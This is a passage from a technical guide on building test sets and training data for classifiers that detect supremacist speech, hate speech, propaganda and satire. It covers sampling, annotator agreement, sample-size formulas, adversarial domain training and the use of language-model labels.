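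| Short constructed sentences | Specific errors, such as flagging every mention of a minority | How often these errors occur in real posts |

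## How is a manually labelled test set built, and how large must it be?

A few hundred texts can be enough for a manually labelled test set, but a rare concept may require reading thousands.

### Writing the definition

The definition has to cover borderline cases before anyone starts reading, or each annotator will decide them differently. Dong and colleagues counted a tweet as extremist if it incited violence against a person or group, openly or by implication, or if it promoted prejudice or hostility based on attributes such as race or religion. They also listed what this covers, including admiration for known extremist groups. A definition for Rampart and Plaza would also have to cover jokes, quotations and news reports about supremacists.

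The wording of a labelling question affects how often annotators agree, because a concrete claim is easier to look for in a text than a judgement. For the SWARM dataset of search results, Tonneau and colleagues turned each Russian propaganda narrative into a yes/no question. Two annotators disagreed on 25% of documents for the question about whether the Russian economy can prosper despite sanctions, but on only 4% for the question about whether the Ukrainian army is weak because it includes homosexuals.

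### Choosing domains and drawing texts

The within-domain and unseen-domain tests described earlier require positive and negative texts from each platform where people will use the classifier, and from at least one platform absent from its training data.

The simplest way to choose texts is to sample them at random. A random sample of 1,000 posts from each platform would contain about 400 supremacist posts from Rampart but only about 10 from Plaza, and chance could make the Plaza count 4 or 16. To find 100 supremacist posts on Plaza, the team would have to read about 10,000. With three annotators per post, one minute per reading and a wage of $37 an hour, that would take 500 hours and cost $18,500.

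*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a manually labelled set of 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries. On average, only 0.7% were hateful. In the Kenyan sample the figure was 0.2%, or about 40 tweets.

#### Keywords

Searching for keywords takes much less work, but it biases the sample. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains that a random sample is representative but inefficient, and that less laborious methods lose some of that coverage.

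In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) measured how much hate speech a keyword search misses. They selected 1,607 Nigerian tweets using 89 words associated with hate and 45 names for often-targeted groups. A third of these tweets were hateful, compared with 0.16% of 30,000 random ones. But 93.8% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the keywords. A test set built with this list would therefore leave out most of the hate speech a classifier has to find.

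Keywords also distort the negative class. Dong and colleagues' search terms included the racist slur "coon", which also retrieved many tweets about Maine Coon cats. They removed the obviously irrelevant tweets before labelling, and 339 of the remaining 542 (63%) were extremist, far more than one would expect on Twitter as a whole.

#### Classifier scores

A better way to find rare positives is to sample more heavily from the posts that an existing classifier scores highest, then use weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose the team scores 100,000 Plaza posts, of which 1,000 are supremacist. It reads one in ten of the 5,000 highest-scoring posts and one in a hundred of the rest.

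| Group | Posts | Posts read | Supremacist posts found | Weight of each post | Estimated supremacist posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 highest scores | 5,000 | 500 | 70 | 10 | 700 |
| All others | 95,000 | 950 | 3 | 100 | 300 |

The team reads 1,450 posts and finds 73 supremacist ones, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about 15. It then weights each post by the number of posts it represents, which gives an estimated total of 1,000 supremacist posts, or 1% of all posts.

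The weights also affect scores. If the classifier under test catches 63 of the 70 posts in the first group and one of the three in the second, it catches 64 of 73, or 88%. With weights, this becomes 730 of 1,000, or 73%. The unweighted figure is too high because most of the 73 posts are ones that are easy to find.

The estimate is least reliable in the second group, where three posts stand for 300. If the team had happened to find one or six, it would have estimated a total of 800 or 1,300. Reading more low-scoring posts reduces this error. Skipping them would leave 300 supremacist posts out of the test, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

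For one NaijaHate sample, Tonneau and colleagues ran ten models on 100 million tweets and labelled 200 high-scoring tweets from each model. Half of the labelled tweets were hateful. Using ten models meant that a hateful tweet missed by one could still be found by another, but a hateful tweet that all ten scored low could not enter the sample. NaijaHate's random sample of 30,000 tweets can include such tweets, but it has only about 48 hateful ones.

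### Hiding the platform from annotators

An annotator who knows that a post comes from Rampart may label doubtful cases "supremacist". The manual labels would then partly repeat the source labels. To prevent this, the team can remove user names, web addresses and mentions of the forum, format all quotations the same way, and show posts from all platforms in random order.

The SWARM codebook told annotators to judge the content and not the source, but each document came with a link they could open if the text was unclear. Some annotators may therefore have seen which outlet a document came from.

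Hiding the context makes some posts hard to label. Among the HateDay tweets labelled neutral that models rated most hateful, Tonneau and colleagues found many replies that may well have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the conversation. A team can show the post that a reply answers without naming the platform. Slang will still reveal the platform of some posts, so it's worth asking annotators to guess the platform of a few dozen to check how well it was hidden.

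### Labelling each text more than once

For HateDay, three annotators labelled every tweet. They first practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha. This measure is similar to kappa but works for any number of annotators, and it is unrelated to the contamination rate α.

Both measures correct for agreement by chance. Suppose two annotators read 200 Rampart posts. They both mark the same 60 as supremacist and the same 100 as not supremacist, and each marks 20 more that the other does not. They agree on 160 posts, or 80%. Each marked 40% of the posts, so they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

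kappa = (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.58

The correction matters most for rare concepts. Two annotators who each marked a random 1% of posts would agree on 98% of all posts, with a kappa of 0. All three HateDay annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets are plainly neutral, so this is little evidence of how well they agreed on hate speech. Their score of 0.7 on the practice posts may not apply to the random tweets either, because the practice posts came from existing hate speech datasets, where hate is more common.

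The team should also compare how often each annotator assigns the positive label. In SWARM, a first round of Polish labels had too many positives, and Tonneau and colleagues had those documents labelled again.

#### Settling disputes

When annotators disagree, HateDay uses the majority label. In SWARM, a third annotator decided the 16% of cases in which the first two disagreed. Dong and colleagues held two rounds of discussion, after which all three annotators agreed. Discussion can uncover a misreading that a vote would keep, but a confident annotator can also talk the others into a mistake. The team should measure agreement before any discussion and keep the individual labels.

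Dropping disputed texts makes the test easier. Kiesel and colleagues did this with their news articles, so the scores apply only to articles on which readers mostly agreed. If a classifier is right on 90% of clear texts and 60% of disputed ones, and 16% of texts are disputed, its accuracy is 85%. Dropping the disputed texts would raise the measured accuracy to 90%.

### What low agreement does to a score

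The earlier formula from Menon and colleagues also applies to wrong manual labels if the errors depend only on a text's true class. As a rough guide, suppose half of the texts are positive and every annotator has the same probability e of mislabelling any text, independently of the others. Kappa is then (1 − 2e)². The table shows the consequences when three annotators vote.

| Kappa | Errors of one annotator | Errors of the majority | ROC AUC of a perfect detector |
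|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8% | 2% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 6% | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 13% | 0.87 |
| 0.11 | 33% | 26% | 0.74 |

The last row has the same kappa as the Saleh tweets, on which the best model Yoder and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.74. This match may be a coincidence, because real annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous texts and often make the same mistakes as each other. Still, better models probably can't score much higher on those labels.

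When a concept is rare, even a careful annotator's errors can distort the test set. Suppose 1% of posts are supremacist, and a single annotator misses 20% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the others. In 10,000 posts, the annotator correctly marks 80 and wrongly marks 99, so more than half of the positive labels are wrong. A detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would have a measured AUC of 0.68 on these labels.

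With three independent annotators and a majority vote, wrong positives fall from 99 to about 3, and the detector scores 0.89. This is a strong reason to have three people read each text, or at least each text that one of them marks as positive. But a vote doesn't help if all three misread the same coded phrase.

### How many texts are enough?

#### Estimating a share

To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a team needs a random sample of this size:

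number of texts = 1.96² × p × (1 − p)/d²

For a share of 40% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 369 texts, so about 370 Rampart posts would be enough to estimate the contamination rate α. For a share of 1%, a margin of five points would be too wide to be useful, and a margin of half a point takes about 1,520 posts.

#### Measuring an ROC AUC

The margins of error given earlier for an AUC of 0.8 are about twice its standard error. A common approximation for the standard error, where A is the AUC, P the number of positives and N the number of negatives, is:

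(standard error)² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (N − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)]/(P × N)

For an AUC of 0.80, the formula gives:

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.027 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.022 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.016 |

With 100 positives, raising the number of negatives from 100 to 9,900 hardly helps. Doubling both classes to 200 examples each helps more and requires far less labelling, if the team can find the positives.

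If two classifiers' AUCs come from separate test sets, each with 100 texts per class, the difference between the AUCs has a standard error of about 0.044, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. Testing both classifiers on one shared test set reduces this error, because the same texts tend to be difficult for both.

### Prevalence and precision

As the example of the Siegel tweets showed, precision falls when positives are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives. If p is the share of positives, then:

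precision = 0.8 × p/(0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

The classifier's precision is 84% on Rampart, where p is 40%, but only 7.5% on Plaza, where p is 1%, because among 1,000 Plaza posts it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 99. On a test set with equal classes, such as the 628 articles of Kiesel and colleagues, its precision would be 89%. A report should therefore give the share of positives next to any precision or F1, and recalculate both for the platform where people will use the classifier.

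For half of the flags on Plaza to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag at most 0.8% of harmless posts. Measuring such a rate to within 0.4 percentage points takes about 1,900 harmless posts, so the 100 that were enough for a rough AUC are far too few.

Rarity also explains part of the low scores on HateDay. Tonneau and colleagues report average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve), which averaged 9.4% on HateDay, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on the HateCheck sentences. These scores are not directly comparable because a random ranking's average precision equals the share of positives, which differs between datasets and is 0.7% in an average HateDay sample.

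But the models also made real mistakes. In each language or country, an average of 16 of the 50 tweets that the best model rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful. Insults that target nobody's identity are much more common on Twitter than hate speech, so a test set needs a realistic number of them.

### Three Arabic web filters ranked by human labels

*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) compares three FastText classifiers for picking good Arabic web pages to train a language model. The test set was 100 pages that people had labelled as high or low quality. All three classifiers learned from source labels, with Wikipedia pages counted as high quality, for example, and raw web pages as low quality, so the test does not compare source labels with manual labels as training data.

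Half of the test pages were in WET, a format for plain text taken from web pages, and half were extracted with a cleaner method. The counts below follow from the published accuracies and F1 scores.

| Filter | High-quality training sources | Low-quality training source | Kept, of 26 good pages | Kept, of 74 poor pages | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wikipedia | WET pages without duplicates | 2 | 0 | 76% | 54% |
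| B | Wikipedia and two other collections | raw WET pages | 9 | 2 | 81% | 66% |
| C | Wikipedia and FineWeb2, a filtered web collection | raw pages from another extraction tool | 25 | 25 | 74% | 81% |

C has the lowest accuracy because it keeps a third of the poor pages, but it clearly has the highest balanced accuracy because A and B reject most of the good pages. AlOtaibi and colleagues measured accuracy on a balanced subset of 52 pages and got the same ranking as balanced accuracy gives, with C at 90%. That figure is probably too high, because C kept only four of the subset's 26 poor pages (15%), compared with 34% of all poor pages.

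A and B also show how source labels can mislead a classifier. Both had learned to reject WET pages, and neither kept any of the three good ones in the test. A was still 94% accurate on the 50 WET pages, because the other 47 were poor and it rejected them all.

The test set is small, but the gap between 25 and 9 of the 26 good pages is too wide to be due to chance. AlOtaibi and colleagues give no score on held-out source labels, so we can't tell from their results how much such a score would have overstated the filters' performance.

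### Can a language model label the test set?

Language models' labels are useful, but they don't yet agree with people's labels closely enough to replace them in a test set. On SWARM, the best model, GPT-5.4, found 70% of the documents that people had marked as supporting a propaganda narrative, and people had marked 76% of the documents it flagged. A test set built from its labels would have contamination rates of about α = 0.24 and β = 0.06. By the usual formula, a perfect detector would have a measured balanced accuracy of about 85% on that test set, compared with about 65% on labels from the blocklist of propaganda sites.

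Some of the model's apparent errors may be the annotators' mistakes, since agreement among them was only 0.54. Newer models may also do better. The problem was larger in the study by Nikolaev and Mattheis, where an expert confirmed only ten of 30 flagged documents.

Language models make systematic errors, which harm a test set more than the error rate alone suggests. If one of the smaller models labelled the SWARM documents, a classifier that also mistakes reports about a narrative for support of it would be marked correct when it made the same mistakes. The risk is greatest when the classifier was trained on the same language model's labels.

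The labels also depend on the language and wording of the instructions. AlOtaibi and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-72B rate the educational value of Arabic pages, and it gave lower scores when the instructions were in Arabic than in English. In SWARM, Tonneau and colleagues deleted one unnecessary sentence from their instructions, which changed 1.7% of the smallest model's labels.

#### Correcting machine labels with human ones

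A team can still use a language model to get more out of a small number of human labels. Tonneau and colleagues recommend correcting estimates for the model's errors instead of treating its labels as true. One way to do this is called prediction-powered inference. The model labels a large random sample, people label a small one, and the model labels the small one too. The small sample shows how far off the model is on average:

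corrected share = machine share in the large sample + (human share − machine share in the small sample)

Suppose the model labels 15% of 10,000 posts as supremacist. In another 400 random posts, people label 42 (10.5%) as supremacist and the model labels 62 (15.5%). Adding the difference between these two shares to the model's original 15% gives a corrected share of 15% + (10.5% − 15.5%) = 10%.

The gain in precision is larger when the model's labels and the human labels disagree less often. If they disagree on 28 of the 400 posts, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the human labels alone. If they disagree on only eight, the margin falls to about 1.5 points, and people would have to read about 1,500 posts to match that without the model. A poor model widens the margin but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the posts that people read are a random sample. If people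 checked only the posts that the model had flagged, the correction would miss every post that the model had wrongly left unflagged.

The same correction works for the share of positives that a classifier catches, but only if the human sample contains enough positives. A random sample of 400 Plaza posts would contain about four. For a rare concept, the team would therefore have to use classifier scores to choose which posts people read, and then weight those posts, as in the earlier example.

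## Can training remove platform cues?

Training can make a classifier rely less on platform cues, but in the clearest test so far the best remedy recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost on unseen outlets. The remedies change the training texts, the loss function, or the labels.

### Changing the training texts

The simplest remedy is to choose negative texts that resemble the positive ones in everything except the concept. If most of Rampart's posts are short, date from 2017 and concern immigration, the neutral class should also contain short posts from 2017 about immigration. Length, date and topic then no longer predict the source label. Yoder and colleagues matched their corpora by type of text, period and topic. But their search for neutral tweets left out slurs, which probably made slurs much rarer in the neutral class. A classifier could therefore still do well on the source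 labels by flagging slurs.

Collecting articles from the same period doesn't remove house style. *FreSaDa* (Ionescu and Chifu, 2021) contains 11,570 French news articles from the same period, about half of them satirical. A model based on short sequences of characters still used "mercredi" and "jeudi" (Wednesday and Thursday) as signs of a regular article, much as weekday names point to Reuters in the ISOT corpus.

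Such habits may be common to many newspapers, because the French classifiers worked well on new publications. Ionescu and Chifu trained on one satirical and one regular source and tested on another pair. A classifier built on CamemBERT, a French version of RoBERTa, was right on 96.5% of the articles, but only 67.1% of the time on headlines alone. Stöckl's German classifier did less well on unseen publishers, but with one source per class, the French and German results both depend heavily on the choice of sources.

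Ionescu and Chifu then computed how similar each training article was to each of 1,427 unlabelled articles from the new publications. They added these similarities as features, so the classifier could give more weight to training articles that resembled the new publications. Accuracy rose to 97.5% on full articles (14 more correct answers out of 1,427) and to 72.7% on headlines. But the unlabelled articles came from the same sources as the test articles, so this method adapts a classifier to a platform known in advance. A team that can also label a few hundred texts from that platform can fine-tune on them, which raised Pall and Yadav's AUC by about 0.2.

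Training on texts about the same subject from the opposite viewpoint can stop a classifier from treating the subject as evidence for a label. Yoder and colleagues added anti-racist texts, which reduced false alarms on harmless mentions of minorities but slightly lowered AUC. But these texts come from their own subreddits and websites, so a classifier can also learn to recognise those sources.

Using several domains per label makes each domain's cues less useful. If Rampart is the only supremacist forum in the data, its members' greeting can identify every positive post, but if there are three equally large forums, it can identify only a third of them. However, a large network can learn a greeting for each forum. The AllSides articles come from 73 outlets, and BERT still identified the correct outlet for 80% of them.

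Filtering removes texts in the positive domains that lack the concept. Yoder and colleagues did this by keeping six of 30 topics. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of Rampart's 4,000 supremacist posts and 20% of its 6,000 other posts. That leaves 3,200 supremacist posts and 1,200 others, so α falls from 0.6 to 0.27. The labels are cleaner, but every remaining Rampart post is labelled positive, so a classifier can still match the labels by recognising Rampart.

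The team could instead keep the 5,600 rejected posts and label them negative. About 14% of these labels would be wrong, because the filter rejected 800 supremacist posts. But Rampart's layout would then occur in both classes, so only the content of a Rampart post would predict its label. The classifier would partly learn the filter's rule, so with a topic filter it would partly learn to detect the topic.

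Manual labels can also provide both positive and negative training examples from the same platform. Yoder and colleagues got their best average score from a mixture in which about one training example in seven had a manual label. One reason may be that most of the manually labelled posts from 4chan and 8chan are negative, so 4chan's style no longer always appears with the positive label. Yoder and colleagues did not test this explanation.

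### Penalising the network for recognising the domain

A neural text classifier has an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called its representation, and a final layer, which predicts the label from those numbers. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts the domain from the same representation. Training adjusts this domain classifier to make its errors smaller, but adjusts the encoder to make them larger. The encoder minimises:

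loss = label error − λ × domain error

Each error is the average of −log(probability the classifier gave to the right answer). The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

For example, Der Postillon's marker "dpo" predicts both the label "satire" and the publication. Suppose that raising the encoder's weight on "dpo" lowers the label error at a rate of 0.5 and the domain error at a rate of 1. With λ = 0.2, raising the weight lowers the loss at a rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so training still raises the weight, but more slowly than with λ = 0. With λ = 0.7, raising the weight increases the loss at a rate of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so training lowers the weight.

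McHardy and colleagues applied this method to about 330,000 German articles from four regular and eleven satirical publications. They split the articles at random and measured test F1 for both detecting satire and identifying the publication.

| Model | F1 for satire | F1 for naming the publication |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 66.5 | 49.3 |
| λ = 0.2 | 66.0 | 39.5 |
| λ = 0.7 | 56.6 | 0.0 |
| Always the commonest class | 0.0 | 37.8 |

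With λ = 0.2, the domain classifier assigned 98.2% of the articles to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the largest publication, and satire detection hardly got worse. McHardy and colleagues also examined which words got the most attention from the network. In the article that opens with "dpo", the ordinary model focused on that marker, while the adversarial one ignored it and focused on the phrase "series of murders". They give only two such examples.

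The experiment doesn't show that the adversarial model is better at detecting satire. Every publication appears in both the training and test data, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model works on a new one. Both models might also have been detecting mainly Der Postillon, which supplied 5,065 of the 9,643 satirical articles. A model that recognised only that site would have a precision of 100% and a recall of about 53%. The ordinary model had a precision of 99.0% and a recall of 50.1%, and the adversarial model's scores with λ = 0.2 were almost the same.

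The encoder's representations may still contain information about the publication even when the domain classifier's F1 for naming it is zero. With λ = 0.7, the domain classifier assigned 98.7% of the articles to the same tiny satirical site. A better test would freeze the encoder and train a new domain classifier on its representations, as McHardy and colleagues did for the model without an adversary.

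### Why hiding the domain hides the label

The satire score fell by ten points at λ = 0.7, and McHardy and colleagues concluded that the two tasks "cannot be entirely untangled". With source labels, this follows from how the labels are made:

1. The domain fixes the source label. Anyone who knows that a post comes from Rampart knows that its label is "supremacist".
2. If a representation hides the domain completely, it gives no information about which domain a post came from. With three supremacist and three neutral platforms of equal size, each platform has a probability of 1/6 for every post.
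3. The probability that a post has the label "supremacist" is the sum of the probabilities of the three supremacist platforms, which is 1/2 for every post.
4. The representation therefore gives no information about the label, and a classifier that uses it can only guess.

Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, turn this into a general limit. They measure uncertainty by entropy H, in bits here. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among six has 2.58. For any representation:

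H(domain | representation) ≤ H(domain | label) + H(label | representation)

The vertical bar means "once what follows is known". With six platforms, hiding the domain completely makes the left side 2.58 bits. Someone who knows the label still has three platforms to choose from, so H(domain | label) is 1.58 bits. That leaves at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, so predicting it is no better than a coin toss. If the classifier instead predicts the label perfectly, the last term is zero, and the uncertainty about the domain can't exceed 1.58 bits. Without losing accuracy, training can at most hide which of the three supremacist platforms a post came from.

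With only Rampart and Plaza, the label identifies the platform, so H(domain | label) is zero, and any representation that predicts the source label perfectly also reveals the platform. Training can therefore require invariance only among several domains that share a label, so that the representation doesn't reveal which of them a text came from.

Correct labels weaken the conflict but don't remove it. Even if people had read and labeled every post on Rampart and Plaza, 97.6% of supremacist posts would still come from Rampart. The concept and the platform share about 0.21 bits of information, so a representation that hid the platform would lose at least that much of the concept's 0.73 bits. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) similarly derives a minimum error for classifiers that must hide the domain when the domain helps predict the label.

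Akuzawa and colleagues propose a training method that stops at this limit. It trains the encoder to make the domain classifier's prediction match the proportions of domains within the label, instead of making the classifier's errors as large as possible. For a post labelled "supremacist", the target is one third for each supremacist platform and zero for the neutral ones. The method did better than the usual adversarial training on one synthetic and three real datasets.

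*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) proves that if invariance within each label holds on both the training domains and a new domain, a model that makes no errors on the training domains makes none on the new one. But a model that makes no errors on source labels calls every laptop thread on Rampart supremacist, so it would make the same mistake on other forums.

Training for invariance across platforms within a source label can penalise a good detector. If 40% of the posts on Rampart and 80% on a second supremacist forum are ideological, a perfect detector flags twice the share of posts on the second forum. Its output therefore partly reveals the forum, and the training objective penalises it for that. The objective should instead require invariance among posts that match on the concept (here, whether they are ideological), which a team can do only if it has labels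 for the concept.

### Triplets of articles

Baly and colleagues tried adversarial training on the AllSides articles, with a second classifier that predicts the outlet, and compared it with a method called triplet loss. A triplet has three articles on the same topic:

- an anchor, such as a left-wing article about immigration from the *Gazette*, a made-up newspaper
- a positive example, such as a left-wing article about immigration from another newspaper, the *Herald*
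- a negative example, such as a right-wing article about immigration from the *Gazette*

Before the ordinary training, the encoder learns to place the anchor closer to the positive example than to the negative one. If D is the distance between two representations and ε is a margin, the loss for each triplet is:

loss = max(D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + ε, 0)

An encoder that groups articles by newspaper might place the anchor 5 units from the *Herald* article and 2 units from the other *Gazette* article. With a margin of 1, the loss is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. If training changes these distances to 2 and 4, the result is −1, so the loss is zero. The encoder can't make the loss small by recognising newspapers, because the negative example is from the same newspaper as the anchor.

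The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen outlets, no remedy | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Unseen outlets, adversarial training | 40.6 | 46.2 |
| Unseen outlets, triplet loss | 46.4 | 51.4 |
| Always the commonest class | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Outlets seen in training, no remedy | 66.2 | 79.8 |

Adversarial training and the triplet loss each improved both networks, and the triplet loss gained about five points more. This ranking is uncertain because it rests on single training runs and only 12 test outlets. Even the best result is only ten points above a program that always gives the same answer. BERT reached 79.8% largely by recognising outlets, so that score is not a realistic target.

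The triplet loss needs articles from the same outlet with different labels, but pure source labelling gives every article from an outlet the same label. Only 1,080 AllSides articles depart from their outlet's usual leaning. Baly and colleagues drew 35,017 triplets, each of which needed at least one of these exceptions, so each exception must have appeared in at least 32 triplets on average. To use this loss, a team with Rampart and Plaza would first have to read Rampart posts and find some that are not supremacist.

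Baly and colleagues also tried the opposite approach and gave the classifier information about the outlet, taken from the profile descriptions of up to 1,000 of its Twitter followers. These descriptions alone predicted the leaning of articles from unseen outlets with 62.7% accuracy, more than any model that used only the article text. Adding BERT's representation of the article raised accuracy to just 63.1% without triplet training, but to 72.0% with it. This is further evidence that triplet training helped BERT learn something useful about the articles. Follower descriptions are sensible evidence for judging outlets, but they can't help to find an article that is unusual for its outlet, because they are the same for every article the outlet publishes.

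### Labels from a language model

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared training labels from a language model with labels from people for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments from the accounts of six political parties. A first language model selected 25,974 comments about immigration, and GPT-5.2 labelled all of them for $28. Crowd workers labelled 3,800 comments for training, which cost $316, and another 1,200 for evaluation. At least three people read each evaluation comment.

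The researchers then trained four networks on each set of labels. The table gives macro-F1 on the human-labelled test comments, averaged over ten training runs.

| Network | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |

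With equal numbers of labels, machine and human labels work about equally well on three of the four networks. The larger set of machine labels does better than the human labels on three networks and costs less than a tenth as much. Only one person read each human-labelled training comment, so more careful human labels might have done better.

When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 a single question, it marked 30.2% of the comments as hostile. The share fell to 21.8% when they asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. This was close to the 21.7% in the human-labelled evaluation set.

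Language models still made systematic errors. On comments about border control, every version the researchers tried found hostility 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did. A classifier can learn such a pattern as easily as a platform cue, and more machine labels won't correct it. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels also made 11% to 30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. Moderators who review only low-confidence cases would therefore miss more of these errors.

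Using a language model to label texts can also bring the source back into the labels if the prompt identifies it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, pairing each statement with different party names or none. Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a model 17.2 percentage points more likely to label a statement negative about immigration, while naming the Greens made it 13.9 points more likely to label the same statement positive. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in models released after those, which date from 2024 or earlier. The later models largely agreed in their judgments of texts without a stated author, but agreed much less when the researchers named one.

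A team should therefore hide the platform from a language model as carefully as it does from human annotators. The layout swap described earlier can show whether the model's labels still depend on the platform.

### The sampling bias that remains

Correct labels would not stop platform cues from predicting the label. Suppose a language model labelled every post on Rampart and Plaza correctly. The laptop threads on Rampart would be negative examples, but 40% of Rampart's posts and 1% of Plaza's would still be positive. The odds that a post is supremacist would be 2 to 3 on Rampart and 1 to 99 on Plaza, so seeing Rampart's layout instead of Plaza's would multiply the odds by 66.

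Training would reward a classifier for using the layout whenever the wording leaves doubt. If a post's wording is five times as common in supremacist posts as in others, the best estimate of the probability that the post is supremacist is 77% on Rampart and 5% on Plaza. Both figures are right for these two sites, but the 77% could be badly wrong on a third site that runs Rampart's software.

The remedy is to train on equal numbers of positive and negative posts from each platform. The layout then no longer predicts the label, and hiding the platform no longer conflicts with detecting the concept. However, positive posts are hard to find on Plaza, and the team would have to label about 100,000 posts to get 1,000 of them. That would cost roughly $110 at the price Hakimi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2, or $8,300 at their rate for crowd workers.

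But when positives are rare, machine labels are as unreliable as a single annotator's. If the model misses 20% of the supremacist posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 55% of the positive labels on Plaza are wrong, compared with 2% on Rampart. People would have to read the 1,790 flagged Plaza posts before training, which is still far less work than reading all 100,000.

### How much label noise a classifier tolerates

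In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied noisy labels in a different task. They wanted to train language models without medical knowledge, so they built classifiers to find and remove medical text in the training data. One type classifies whole documents, and the other classifies each token.

In one experiment, a language model labelled whole documents or sentences, and the researchers copied each label to every token inside, much like copying a forum's label to its posts. Token classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse than ones trained on labels for each token, probably because ordinary words occur in both medical and non-medical documents, so their wrong labels largely cancel out. Rampart's layout never occurs on Plaza, so the wrong labels on Rampart's laptop threads can't cancel out in the same way.

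Rathi and Radford tested whether a strong classifier can improve on a weak one that supplies its labels. They trained a classifier on a small network, used it to label new text, and then used those labels to train a classifier on a network 17 times as large. The large network did better than the small one at classifying tokens but consistently worse at classifying documents. This may be because each document provides hundreds of token examples but only one document example, so errors in the token labels have more chance to average out.

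Judging posts is closer to judging documents, so the result suggests that a larger network won't correct for weak labels on posts. The evidence is indirect because the wrong labels came from a small model's mistakes, not from a platform.

When the researchers randomly flipped some of their best token classifier's decisions, even a small rise in its error rate made the filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text partly made up for a poor classifier but also removed more harmless text. These results are for language models, which can learn from the few medical passages that a filter misses. A classifier trained on filtered forum posts would probably be less affected by a few leftover laptop threads.

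Rathi and Radford also kept the large network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its representations, because they expected this to pick up fewer accidental correlations than training the whole network. Anyone training on source labels could do the same.

### Are source labels worth training on?

The evidence conflicts on how well source labels work compared with manual labels. Yoder and colleagues found that source labels did about as well as manual labels from the same datasets and usually better than manual labels from other datasets. At SemEval-2019, training on 645 manual labels worked better than training on 754,000 publisher labels, and most of the leading teams did not use the larger set.

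Part of the explanation is probably how well a source label predicts the concept. One measure of this is the share of texts with the concept in the positive domains minus the share in the negative ones, which equals 1 − α − β. This difference is 0.39 for Rampart and Plaza and at most about 0.65 for the filtered corpus of Yoder and colleagues. Among the four Dutch newspapers with the most rated articles, the shares of partisan articles differ by at most 0.05. By the theory of Menon and colleagues, label noise makes the bound on the remaining error about 1.5 times larger for a difference of 0.65 and 20 times larger for one of 0.05, even without platform cues. Researchers can estimate the difference by reading a sample of texts before training.

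The manual labels also differed between the two studies. At SemEval, the 645 training articles and the manually labeled test articles came from the same annotation project and followed the same definition. In the transfer tests by Yoder and colleagues, the manual labels came from other projects, some with a narrower definition of white supremacy. Source labels can therefore compete with manual labels from other projects, but it is hard for them to beat manual labels made for the same task.

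Labels from a language model are now the more important alternative. Hakimi and colleagues did not include source labels in their comparison and tested only on comments from the same TikTok accounts, so the advantage of language-model labels on a new platform is unknown. But on Tonneau and colleagues' propaganda documents, the best model's labels agreed with people's labels far better than labels from a list of websites did.

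A team that trains only on labels from a language model can still use source labels to choose which texts to label. A random Rampart post is 40 times as likely to be supremacist as a random Plaza post, so a team that needs positive examples should start with Rampart, then look for harmless posts on the same forum.
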